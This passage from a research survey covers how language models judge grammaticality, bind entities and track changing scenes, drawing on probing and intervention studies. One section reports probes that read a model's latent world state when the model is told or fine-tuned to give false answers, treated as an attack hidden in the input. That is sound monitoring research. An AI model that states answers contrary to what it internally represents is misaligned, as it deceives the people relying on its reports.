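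*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a thought experiment. A model trained on text with the word "grammatical" removed would learn as much about sentence structure as one trained on the full text, but it couldn't answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

### Do models consult their own probabilities?

Song and colleagues tested whether the answers draw on the probabilities at all. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. Of the 1,048 minimal pairs in the grammar task, 670 came from BLiMP, a large collection generated from templates, and 378 came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The researchers used eight prompts to ask about the pairs, including "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"

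All the models scored above chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when Song and colleagues compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods agreed poorly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond the chance level expected from the two methods' accuracies, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, for example, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that each made only about a third of its errors on pairs the other also got wrong.

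The main test was whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's, as they should if the model uses its probabilities to answer. But every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so its answers might predict its own probabilities best even if it doesn't use them. To account for this, Song and colleagues included very similar models, among them OLMo models that differ only in the order in which they received the same training texts. They also measured how similar the probabilities were for each pair of models and adjusted for that similarity.

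They found that a model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than a similar model's did. On the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Among the OLMo models, comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities instead of a sibling's lowered the correlation by 0.01 on these pairs and changed it by less than 0.001 on the full set. More similar models did predict each other better, so the answers contain information about grammar, but that information isn't specific to the model that gives them.

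The result was the same for word prediction, the task every language model performs. Song and colleagues gave the models 4,000 sentence beginnings, each with two possible final words. Half came from Wikipedia and news articles, and on these almost every model chose the real word by either method. The other half were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the two methods agree. Even there, a model's answers had no special connection to its own probabilities.

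This is a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. They also took the models' answers right after the words "My answer is", so the models had no chance to reason in writing. Other research on whether models can report on themselves has found some positive results, but mostly after special training.

### When asking works better

Measuring probabilities can also underestimate a model's ability. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on emphasis, which can decide whether a sentence fits its context. If someone asks *Who did Phil give a book to?*, the reply *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR* is fine, but *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* is odd. Pasternak used 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis with capitals, bold type, italics and similar devices.

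Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. Small models did much worse when asked to choose between the sentences, but the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked than when judged by their probabilities. Pasternak attributes this to chatbots rarely emphasising a word without a reason in the preceding text. Both sentences are therefore unlikely outputs, and the difference between them is hard to see in the probabilities. When the sentences are already in the prompt, the model doesn't have to produce the emphasis.

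To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with probabilities. Pasternak compares the two measurements to speaking and understanding, and argues that neither is the one true measure of what a model knows about language.

### Grammatical or merely likely

Critics of the probability method argue that it doesn't measure grammar. A sentence can be improbable because it contains rare words or describes a strange event. The small model GPT-2, for instance, gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people usually write about one moon. If probability reflects only what people tend to write, a model that gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet* might have no knowledge of grammar.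 In that case, its answers to questions about grammar couldn't contradict such knowledge.

Hu and colleagues answer with a simple theory of where sentences come from. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1), but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over all m and g

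If errors are rare, with a small probability ε, a grammatical sentence almost always comes from its own message, so P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m). An ungrammatical version s′ with one error has P(s′) ≈ ε A P(m), where A depends on how many other errors the writer could have made and which other messages s′ might express. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log [(1 − ε) / (εA)]

The probability of the message cancels out when we compare two versions of a sentence that share the same message. Suppose that writers make an error once in a hundred sentences and that each sentence can go wrong in ten equally likely ways. The grammatical sentence is then about a thousand times as probable as any one of its ungrammatical versions. But an ungrammatical sentence with a common message will still be more probable than a grammatical one whose message is ten thousand times rarer. *The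 moon emerge*, for example, is more probable because it is close to *The moon emerges*.

The theory predicts that probabilities will distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well in matched pairs but badly when the sentences are unmatched. Hu and colleagues tested its predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The critics are right about single sentences, but their objection is much weaker for well-matched pairs.

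The argument assumes that people are about equally likely to make an error whatever they want to express. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives *The key to the cabinets are on the table* as a counterexample. People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb, so a model trained on their writing may assign the error a fairly high probability, whatever else it has learned about agreement.

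### A grammaticality signal in the hidden states

Wang and colleagues looked for a signal of grammaticality that isn't just probability. They damaged 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions, using the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. They tested the probe on grammatical errors designed by linguists, which look quite different from the random damage.

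In six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the probe identified the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for probability. It was also better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were pooled. Probability did better on pairs such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*, where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. The two scores were weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47), so the probe wasn't simply recovering each sentence's probability.

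The probe also beat the models' answers on every English benchmark. That comparison favours the probe, which learned from tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the six models saw only a few examples in the prompt and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

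θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe uses a single direction, θ, and classifies a state x as grammatical if θᵀx is positive. To check whether the direction tracks probability, Li and Kim built it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.19 percentage points.

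The signal appears as soon as a sentence becomes ungrammatical. In *These dogs likes to jump*, the state at *likes* can already reveal the error. Li and Kim found such a signal in all 25 models, though not for every kind of error. The text states can therefore contain evidence of an error before anyone asks a question. However, in five of the strongest models, the successful probes classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly, where chance is 50%.

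A direction that works for many kinds of error also reveals little about how the model parsed a particular sentence. It may indicate that *The keys to the cabinet is* contains a mistake without indicating which noun the model took as the subject. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet connected the signal to how models represent sentence structure. Neither probe study tested whether models use the signal when they answer.

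### Between the hidden states and the answer

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied structure more directly by asking who does what. In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary is supposed to leave. In *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John. Someone who always picks the nearest noun will understand the sentence with *told* and misunderstand the one with *promised*. Lu and colleagues wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind, and took three measurements:

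- **Answer:** whether the model gives the right name a higher probability after a question such as *Who is understood to leave early?*, or prefers the right one of two paraphrases.
- **Readout:** whether a hidden state already favours the right name when it passes directly through the model's output layer. This layer multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix W to give every token a score, and normally it receives only the state from the last layer. Lu and colleagues applied it at every layer, compared the two names' scores in Wh, and reported the best layer.
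- **Probe:** whether a trained classifier can recover the right name from the hidden states, again at the best layer.

| Model | Answer | Readout | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |

The readout helps to locate the loss. A probe might succeed by learning the task itself, but the readout uses the model's own output layer with no extra training. If the readout is right and the answer is wrong, the model had the information in a form its output layer could use, and the error arose later. If only the probe is right, the information is present but doesn't yet favour the right name. In Qwen3-14B, this second case accounts for the whole gap between 79.2% and 100%.

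The readout also has weaknesses. Training fits the output layer to the last layer's states, so a low score in an earlier layer may only mean that its states have a different format, as Lu and colleagues point out. They also applied the readout to the sentence without a question, when the model had no reason to write either name next. The tie at 79.2% may therefore be a coincidence.

The gap in Qwen3-14B also depends heavily on how Lu and colleagues asked the question and scored the answers. Balancing the order of the options removed most of the gap. The model's accuracy rose to between 91.7% and 93.8%, and it did slightly better on the *promised* sentences than on the *told* ones. Lu and colleagues reject option order as an explanation, but their evidence comes from Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy stayed at 50% to 56% after the same correction. With another scoring method, Qwen3-14B got only half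 of the *promised* sentences right.

The probe results for the smaller models are doubtful for a different reason. A probe could learn that the verb *promise* goes with the first noun without detecting whether the model had worked out who leaves. Lu and colleagues tested for this by using verbs that were not in the probes' training data. The probes for Qwen3-14B still classified about 89% to 94% of the *promised*-type sentences correctly, but those for the six smaller models did much worse. The best evidence that a model has represented the structure therefore comes from Qwen3-14B, which is also the only model that answers well once the options are balanced.

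Interventions suggest that the model's output uses somewhat different information from what the probe detects. Pushing Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states along the direction the probe had found changed none of its answers, but copying in states from a similar sentence did help. In the two instruction-tuned models that Lu and colleagues tested this way, copying helped most about ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. In the two base models, which had no such tuning, copying and the probe worked best at nearly the same layer.

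### What a wrong answer implies about the parse

Suppose a model is asked whether *The keys to the cabinet is on the desk* is grammatical, and it answers yes. It may have taken *cabinet* as the subject, or it may tend to answer yes to everything. Comparing the probabilities it gives to *are* and *is* after *The keys to the cabinet* helps to tell which. If *are* is more probable, the model has probably linked the verb to the right noun, and the fault lies in how it answers. If *is* is more probable, the model is more likely to have mistaken the subject, although *is* may simply be the more common word. A higher probability for *are* after *The key to the cabinets*, where *is* is correct, would rule that out.

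This reasoning assumes that the model reads the sentence the same way in both tests, but it may not. The probability test usually presents the sentence alone, whereas a prompt often puts the question first, where it can influence the text states. This effect may be small, as it was when Waldis and colleagues placed an instruction before a text. But when a prompt contains both sentences, the first can also influence the states of the second.

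Sometimes the benchmark's labels are at fault. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) notes that templates can generate sentence pairs in which native speakers don't perceive the intended contrast, and that acceptability is a matter of degree. A model whose result differs from the label on such a pair may have parsed both sentences correctly.

Even a correct judgment that a sentence is grammatical is weak evidence of how the model parsed it. *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* is grammatical, and a model can judge it so while the rejected reading, in which the man hunted the deer, still influences what it writes next, as in Ding's experiments. Questions about who did what, like those of Lu and colleagues, test the parse more directly, but their results show that the order of the options can strongly affect the answers. A wrong answer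 is good evidence of a misparse only if it persists when the wording and the order of the options change, and the model's probabilities show the same mistake.

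## Whether a model keeps track of a described scene as it reads

*John promised Mary to leave* describes a single event, but most texts describe a situation that changes from sentence to sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes. In one, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1 and the jar in Box 2. Instructions follow to add a watch to Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. The text ends with *Box 1 contains the*, which the model has to continue. A correct continuation names the peach, the watch and the apple, although no sentence mentions all three.

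A model could arrive at this answer in two ways. It could update the scene as it reads, so that after each sentence the newest hidden states contain the current contents of every box. It would then only have to pick out Box 1 when the question arrives. Alternatively, it could leave the information from each sentence in that sentence's hidden states, with tags that show which objects and boxes belong together, and work out what Box 1 contains only when asked. Causal attention allows both, because it only prevents the model from going back and changing the states at *the apple is in Box 0* after the apple has moved.

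### Early evidence for a running scene

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a representation of the whole scene in two older models, BART and T5. They first trained the models further to continue two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game with rooms, doors and chests. Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states which statements about the current scene were true.

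With T5, the probe got every statement about the scene right for 14.3% of the Alchemy scenes and 53.8% of the TextWorld scenes. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start would have been right for 0% and 9.7%. The probe's advantage is much smaller for individual beakers, 75.5% against 62.7%, because most beakers never change. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), later work by Kim and Schuster showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

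Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use these states. They wrote pairs of texts with the same beginning, one of which ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They then replaced the first text's hidden states at the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. The combination corresponds to a scene that neither text describes, with both beakers empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two texts' unmodified states.

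However, these states come from the words that first describe each beaker, such as *the second beaker has 2 green*. They can reflect a later draining only because BART and T5 use an encoder, in which each token attends to the tokens both before and after it. In a causal model, the states at those words cannot depend on the instructions that follow. The experiment therefore shows that a network can work out a changed scene before anyone asks about a particular beaker, but not that it updates the scene sentence by sentence. Training may also have encouraged the network to represent the changed scene, since representing which beakers are empty helps a model predict the next instruction.

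### How a model links Alice to Laos

Even a scene in which nothing changes requires more than storing the words. In *Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.*, the model has to represent which person goes with which country. Researchers call this link a binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models encode it by adding one vector to another. For the k-th pair in the text, the hidden states at the name and the country are approximately

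Z_name = f(name) + b(k)

Z_country = g(country) + c(k)

The content vectors f and g represent the particular person and country. The binding vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on which pair the word belongs to. *Alice* and *Laos* get the vectors for the first pair, and *Bob* and *Peru* get the vectors for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose binding vector corresponds to Bob's.

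If this account is right, swapping the binding vectors should swap the answers. To get the difference between the two vectors for countries, Δ = c(2) − c(1), Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the state of the first country from that of the second in many texts with random names and countries. On average the contents cancel out, which leaves the difference in binding. They then added Δ to the first country and subtracted it from the second:

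Z_Laos + Δ ≈ g(Laos) + c(2)

Z_Peru − Δ ≈ g(Peru) + c(1)

*Laos* now has the binding vector that goes with Bob, and *Peru* the one that goes with Alice. Feng and Steinhardt made such changes in LLaMA-30b, using similar texts about capital cities, and scored its answers against the original text:

| States changed | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
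| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries and names, random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping either the countries or the names reverses nearly every answer. Swapping both restores the original pairs, so the answers are correct again. Random vectors of the same length have no effect, so the swaps don't work simply by disturbing the model.

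Binding vectors taken from one kind of text can work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the bindings from texts about three people and their countries, then inserted vectors from texts about coloured shapes. The model answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 88% for vectors from the country texts themselves and about 33% by chance. Binding vectors also worked more reliably in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model linked the words in another way.

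### Three ways to retrieve the answer

Prakash and colleagues also found that models mark characters and objects by their order of mention. Both studies used very short texts with only a few pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the list to 20 and found that order alone no longer explains how models retrieve the answer. They distinguish three mechanisms, which one of their examples separates neatly. The original text is

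*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?*

A second text pairs some of the people with different things and asks about Ann:

*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the answer state from the second text into the first, at a layer where the model had worked out where to look but had not yet fetched the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

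| Mechanism | What the copied state points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | *jam* |
| Lexical | whatever goes with *Ann* | *ale* |
| Reflexive | the word *pie* itself | *pie* |

Causal attention makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions. In *Tim loves tea*, the state at *Tim* can't contain information about tea, because *tea* comes later. So the model can't answer *Who loves tea?* by searching for a name marked with *tea*. It has to use *tea* to get a pointer to *Tim*, and then follow the pointer.

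Since *pie* was also the correct answer in the second text, the copied state might have contained the answer rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a different second text, whose answer, *cod*, did not occur in the first. If the state had already contained *cod*, the model would have given that answer, but it did not. When they copied the state one layer later, the model answered *cod*.

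Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2b, the model they studied most closely, and many other answers came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the i-th possible answer:

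score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for clauses in the middle. A term in square brackets equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. The w's are weights fitted to the data.

The formula reproduced Gemma's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. An account based only on position, in which the model points to exactly one clause, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. Replacing the single clause with a bell curve over positions raised that account's score to between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

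### Reading the pairs from the text states

Because the text states contain binding vectors, a researcher can try to recover who lives where without asking the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They first applied simple classifiers to the hidden state at each token to detect names, countries, foods and occupations. They then paired each country, food or occupation with the name whose binding information matched best. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

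Each test text contained six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on sentences made from templates, and tested them on similar sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the probes' outputs with Tulu's answers to questions about each fact. Exact match is the share of texts with all six facts right and no extra ones. The Jaccard index, which gives credit for partly correct lists, is the number of facts that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

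| Text and condition | Exact match, answers | Exact match, probes | Jaccard, answers | Jaccard, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
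| Spanish story, altered model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the text, so it could have changed how the model read the text. The probes' results show that it hardly did, since the pairs in the text states stayed nearly the same. But Tulu got at least one answer wrong for almost every text. More than half of its individual answers were still right, as the Jaccard index of about 0.5 implies. Feng and colleagues treat the instruction as an attack hidden in the input, but a model that gives wrong answers because it was told to is following the instruction. The experiment shows that a model's answers can change while its reading of the text stays nearly the same, but it doesn't show that this happens when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

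Feng and colleagues trained Tulu to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Afterward, none of its answers were correct, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. The probes' exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09, and their Jaccard index fell from 0.78 to 0.68.

In a third experiment, the text stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the bindings in its hidden states were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the bindings were much less biased than the answers. Part of the error therefore arises during reading, when the model links a job to the wrong gender, and part when it answers. A probe can't correct the errors made during reading, because the hidden states already contain them.

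These probes are unlikely to rely on information that the model doesn't use, because of how Feng and colleagues located the binding information. They took a text about two people and moved both binding vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then shifted the name's state in a direction x and the country's state in a direction y, asked where each person lived, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the correct answer. With no shift, F is 0.5. It rises when x and y are directions that the model uses to link a name to a country. The second derivative

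H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ F(x, y)

summarises the effect of all such pairs of directions, and Feng and colleagues kept the 50 most important of the model's 5,120 dimensions. Since they found these dimensions by measuring answers, ordinary answering must depend on them. When they used 50 random dimensions instead, exact match fell to zero.

It is unclear what goes wrong when the model is told to answer the opposite. It may retrieve the correct country in its answer states and then replace it, or never retrieve it. The method is also less reliable with more than two people. With three, the measure of binding did not clearly separate the second from the third. It also depended partly on the order in which the names and attributes appeared.

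### Objects that move between boxes

Nobody moves in the texts about Alice and Bob. Tang and colleagues studied what happens when the scene changes, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, the word *the* in *Box 1 contains the*. One set of probes was trained to predict which of seven boxes, if any, held each object, and another to predict whether each object was in the box the question asked about.

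For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the whole scene were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama-13B (chance is about 12%). The probes for the box in question were right almost 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern. The answer state thus contains information about the contents of the box in question but little about the other boxes.

The model could still be tracking the whole scene, since the contents of Box 2 could be in the text states even if an answer about Box 1 doesn't need them. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes on the states at the box number in each instruction, such as the *2* in *Remove the jar from Box 2*, to predict what that box contained at that point. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually in it. At the word *the*,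 after the question, the figures were 63% and 57%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures at the box numbers were somewhat better, at 51% and 15%.

Tang and colleagues found that probes could decode the earlier and later contents of the box at around the same layers, which suggests that the model collects the relevant pieces from the text in parallel. If the model instead worked through the changes in order after the question arrived, one layer after another, probes should have found the original contents in early layers and the later contents in later layers.

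The evidence that models don't keep track of a scene as they read has two weaknesses. The probes at the box numbers used only the last layer, where hidden states mainly serve to predict the next token, so earlier layers might contain more information about the scene. The models also did badly at the task in the format used for probing. CodeLlama-13B named a box's exact contents in 1% to 23% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26% to 56%, depending on the number of changes to the box. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached 91% after one change and 57% after seven. A model that handles the task well might represent more of the scene as it reads.

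### How a removal can affect the wrong box

An instruction such as *Put the watch into Box 1* leads the model to bind the watch to Box 1, much as the initial description does for the peach. The model uses mostly different attention heads for the first steps in the two cases, but the heads do similar work and use the same part of the hidden state to pass on the object's position.

Removing an object is harder because the old binding stays in place. Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the object as removed, which makes it less likely to appear in the answer. The tag also affects answers about other boxes. After *Remove the apple from Box 1*, the apple ranked lower relative to other objects when the question was about Box 0.

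Probes detected the tag at both the object and the box number, but more accurately at the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased it at the box number, the answers didn't change. When they erased it at the object, in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. The model therefore used the copy at the object, even though the other copy was easier to decode. Causal attention helps explain why this copy applies so widely. In *Remove the jar from Box 2*, the state at *jar* can't include information from *Box 2*, which comes later, so the tag there can't depend on which box the instruction names.

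Tang and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a text in which two boxes hold the same kind of object. Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The text then says to remove the pill from Box 0, and the model has to name what is in Box 3.

As the model reads the description of the boxes, it binds one pill to Box 0, and the other pill and the jar to Box 3. When it reads *Remove the pill*, it tags *pill* as removed. When asked about Box 3, it follows the bindings to both the jar and the pill, but the tag suppresses the pill. The model answers *jar*, although nobody has taken anything out of Box 3.

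Tang and colleagues predicted this error and two others from the mechanism, and then tested them on 300 texts each. The last two columns give the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of object is in two boxes, and one is removed | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
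| An object is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% |

The original test could not expose these errors because each object was in only one box, so removing it from the whole scene always gave the right answer. The second situation is less convincing than the first, because a sensible reader might assume that the writer named the wrong box and meant the object to be removed. In the third situation, the result for Llama-3.1-70B shows that the larger model usually takes into account the order of the removal and the return, which a simple tag can't do.

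Tang and colleagues tested whether the tag causes the errors by erasing it in texts where the object was missing from the answer. In the two-pill situation, this restored the object to the answer in about three quarters of cases in both models. When the object had been removed and put back, so that the model also had to get the order of events right, it worked in only 24% of cases for CodeLlama-13B.

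### Fixed pairs and changing scenes

The two lines of research are consistent if a model, as it reads, stores roughly what each sentence contributes. In a text about where Alice and Bob live, those contributions make up the whole scene, so probes can recover it before the model answers. In a text about moving objects, the current scene depends on several sentences at once, and the model does most of the combining when it gets the question. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since Tulu-2-13b and CodeLlama-13B both descend from Llama 2. But neither study included the other's test, so this explanation remains an inference.

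Training can also produce a network that keeps a running state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes methods by which models trained on sequences of shuffles come to represent, in the hidden state at each position, the arrangement reached so far. Tang and colleagues suggest that their own models keep no such running state because the instructions name the objects, and the models can still retrieve those names when the question arrives. This agrees with the earlier finding that what a hidden state contains depends on what was useful in training.

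Keeping old information about a scene can help a model answer questions about characters' false beliefs. In a story from *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, and Julia then moves it to a leather pouch. Nicholas still believes the harmonica is in the bag, but a model that kept only the current scene would have lost that location. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that larger models in the Olmo2 family answered questions about such false beliefs more accurately.

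### Scenes that are hard to work out at the end

Models can answer many questions about changing scenes without representing the whole scene. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people and a range of models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People gave the right location 75% of the time when they had to name it and 79% when they chose between options. Even Pythia with 410 million parameters matched people at choosing between options, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right on both tests. However, a model can often work out where an object ended up by finding the last sentence in which the object moves. Tang and colleagues asked what a box contained, which can require information about several objects.

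Drożdż and Heilbron also tested tracking separately from answering. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their accuracy by up to 52 percentage points when they had to name the location. It did not raise accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong locations, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Before this training, the models could already distinguish the locations but were bad at answering questions.

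Finding the last relevant sentence works for only some kinds of change. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, the last assignment gives the answer. If it adds 5 to x or swaps x with y, the result depends on earlier values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on all these kinds of change. The models did well when variables kept their values or received new ones. With additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached a length somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. One would expect these results from models that retrieve pieces of the text at the end, although the study didn't examine hidden states.

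The same study compared transformers, the type of network described so far, with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running state by design. At each token it updates a table S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The first term scales down the old table by a factor α and removes some or all of what it stored under the key k, and the second stores a new value v there. Small recurrent networks trained on up to 256 changes remained accurate on 64,000 when the changes were new values or additions. Small transformers trained on the same lengths became less accurate on longer sequences, and didn't fully learn swaps even at the lengths they trained on. But a recurrent design isn't enough by itself, since models that combined both designs and were trained on ordinary text, but not on these tasks specifically, did no better than chance on swaps.

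A transformer can also keep track of a scene by writing it down. In one condition of *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, the model wrote out where each person and object was, and what each person believed, after every step of the story. It can then work out the next step from the latest written state instead of the whole story. Similarly, Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought improves tracking because the model has to carry its tags over shorter stretches of text.

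## When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one

Feng and colleagues told or trained Tulu to give wrong answers about who lives where, and probes could still recover most of the right ones. *Legible Failures* looks for the same mismatch in ordinary mistakes. If a probe finds the right answer in a model's hidden states just before the model gives a wrong one, that alone doesn't show that the model knew the answer and didn't say it.

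### Eight tasks and one query

Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as *pilot: inspect*, followed by 64 random tokens and then a query, such as *The task for pilot is:*. The model answers this query correctly if it scores *inspect* above the other 24 action words in the experiment. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so the model can't answer from its weights and has to use the binding between *pilot* and *inspect* from the list.

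The probe predicts the task from the hidden state at the last token of the query. For each model, the researchers trained the probe on 200 prompts, chose the layer with another 200 and tested the probe on a final 200. They studied 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, two of which made too few mistakes to analyse. In the other 14, the probe was right on 32% of the model's errors on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight listed tasks. It was right on 65% of the errors in OPT-1.3B but did worse than random guessing in the two smallest models.

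To check that the probe's output depends on the query and not just on the list, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns. A probe that used only the list would be right one time in eight. The probes beat that rate in 15 of the 16 models, by 0.371 on average, but this check also included prompts the models answered correctly.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output. They changed the answer state h to

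h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_answer) / ‖μ_probe − μ_answer‖

Here μ_answer is the average state for prompts whose correct task is the one the model gave, and μ_probe is the average for the task the probe predicts. The length of h is ‖h‖, and α was 0.5. If the probe and the model agree, the state stays the same. With six pairs and a longer distractor text, steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved only from 25% to 29%. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected 10% to 67% of the errors, while random vectors of the same length corrected 2% to 18%. Steering also made 3% to 36% of the originally correct answers wrong.

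The method worked only for pairs that stayed the same. When a later instruction replaced a task, the probe did little better than guessing on the cases the model got wrong. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for objects that move between boxes.

### A wrong answer from scores that contain the right one

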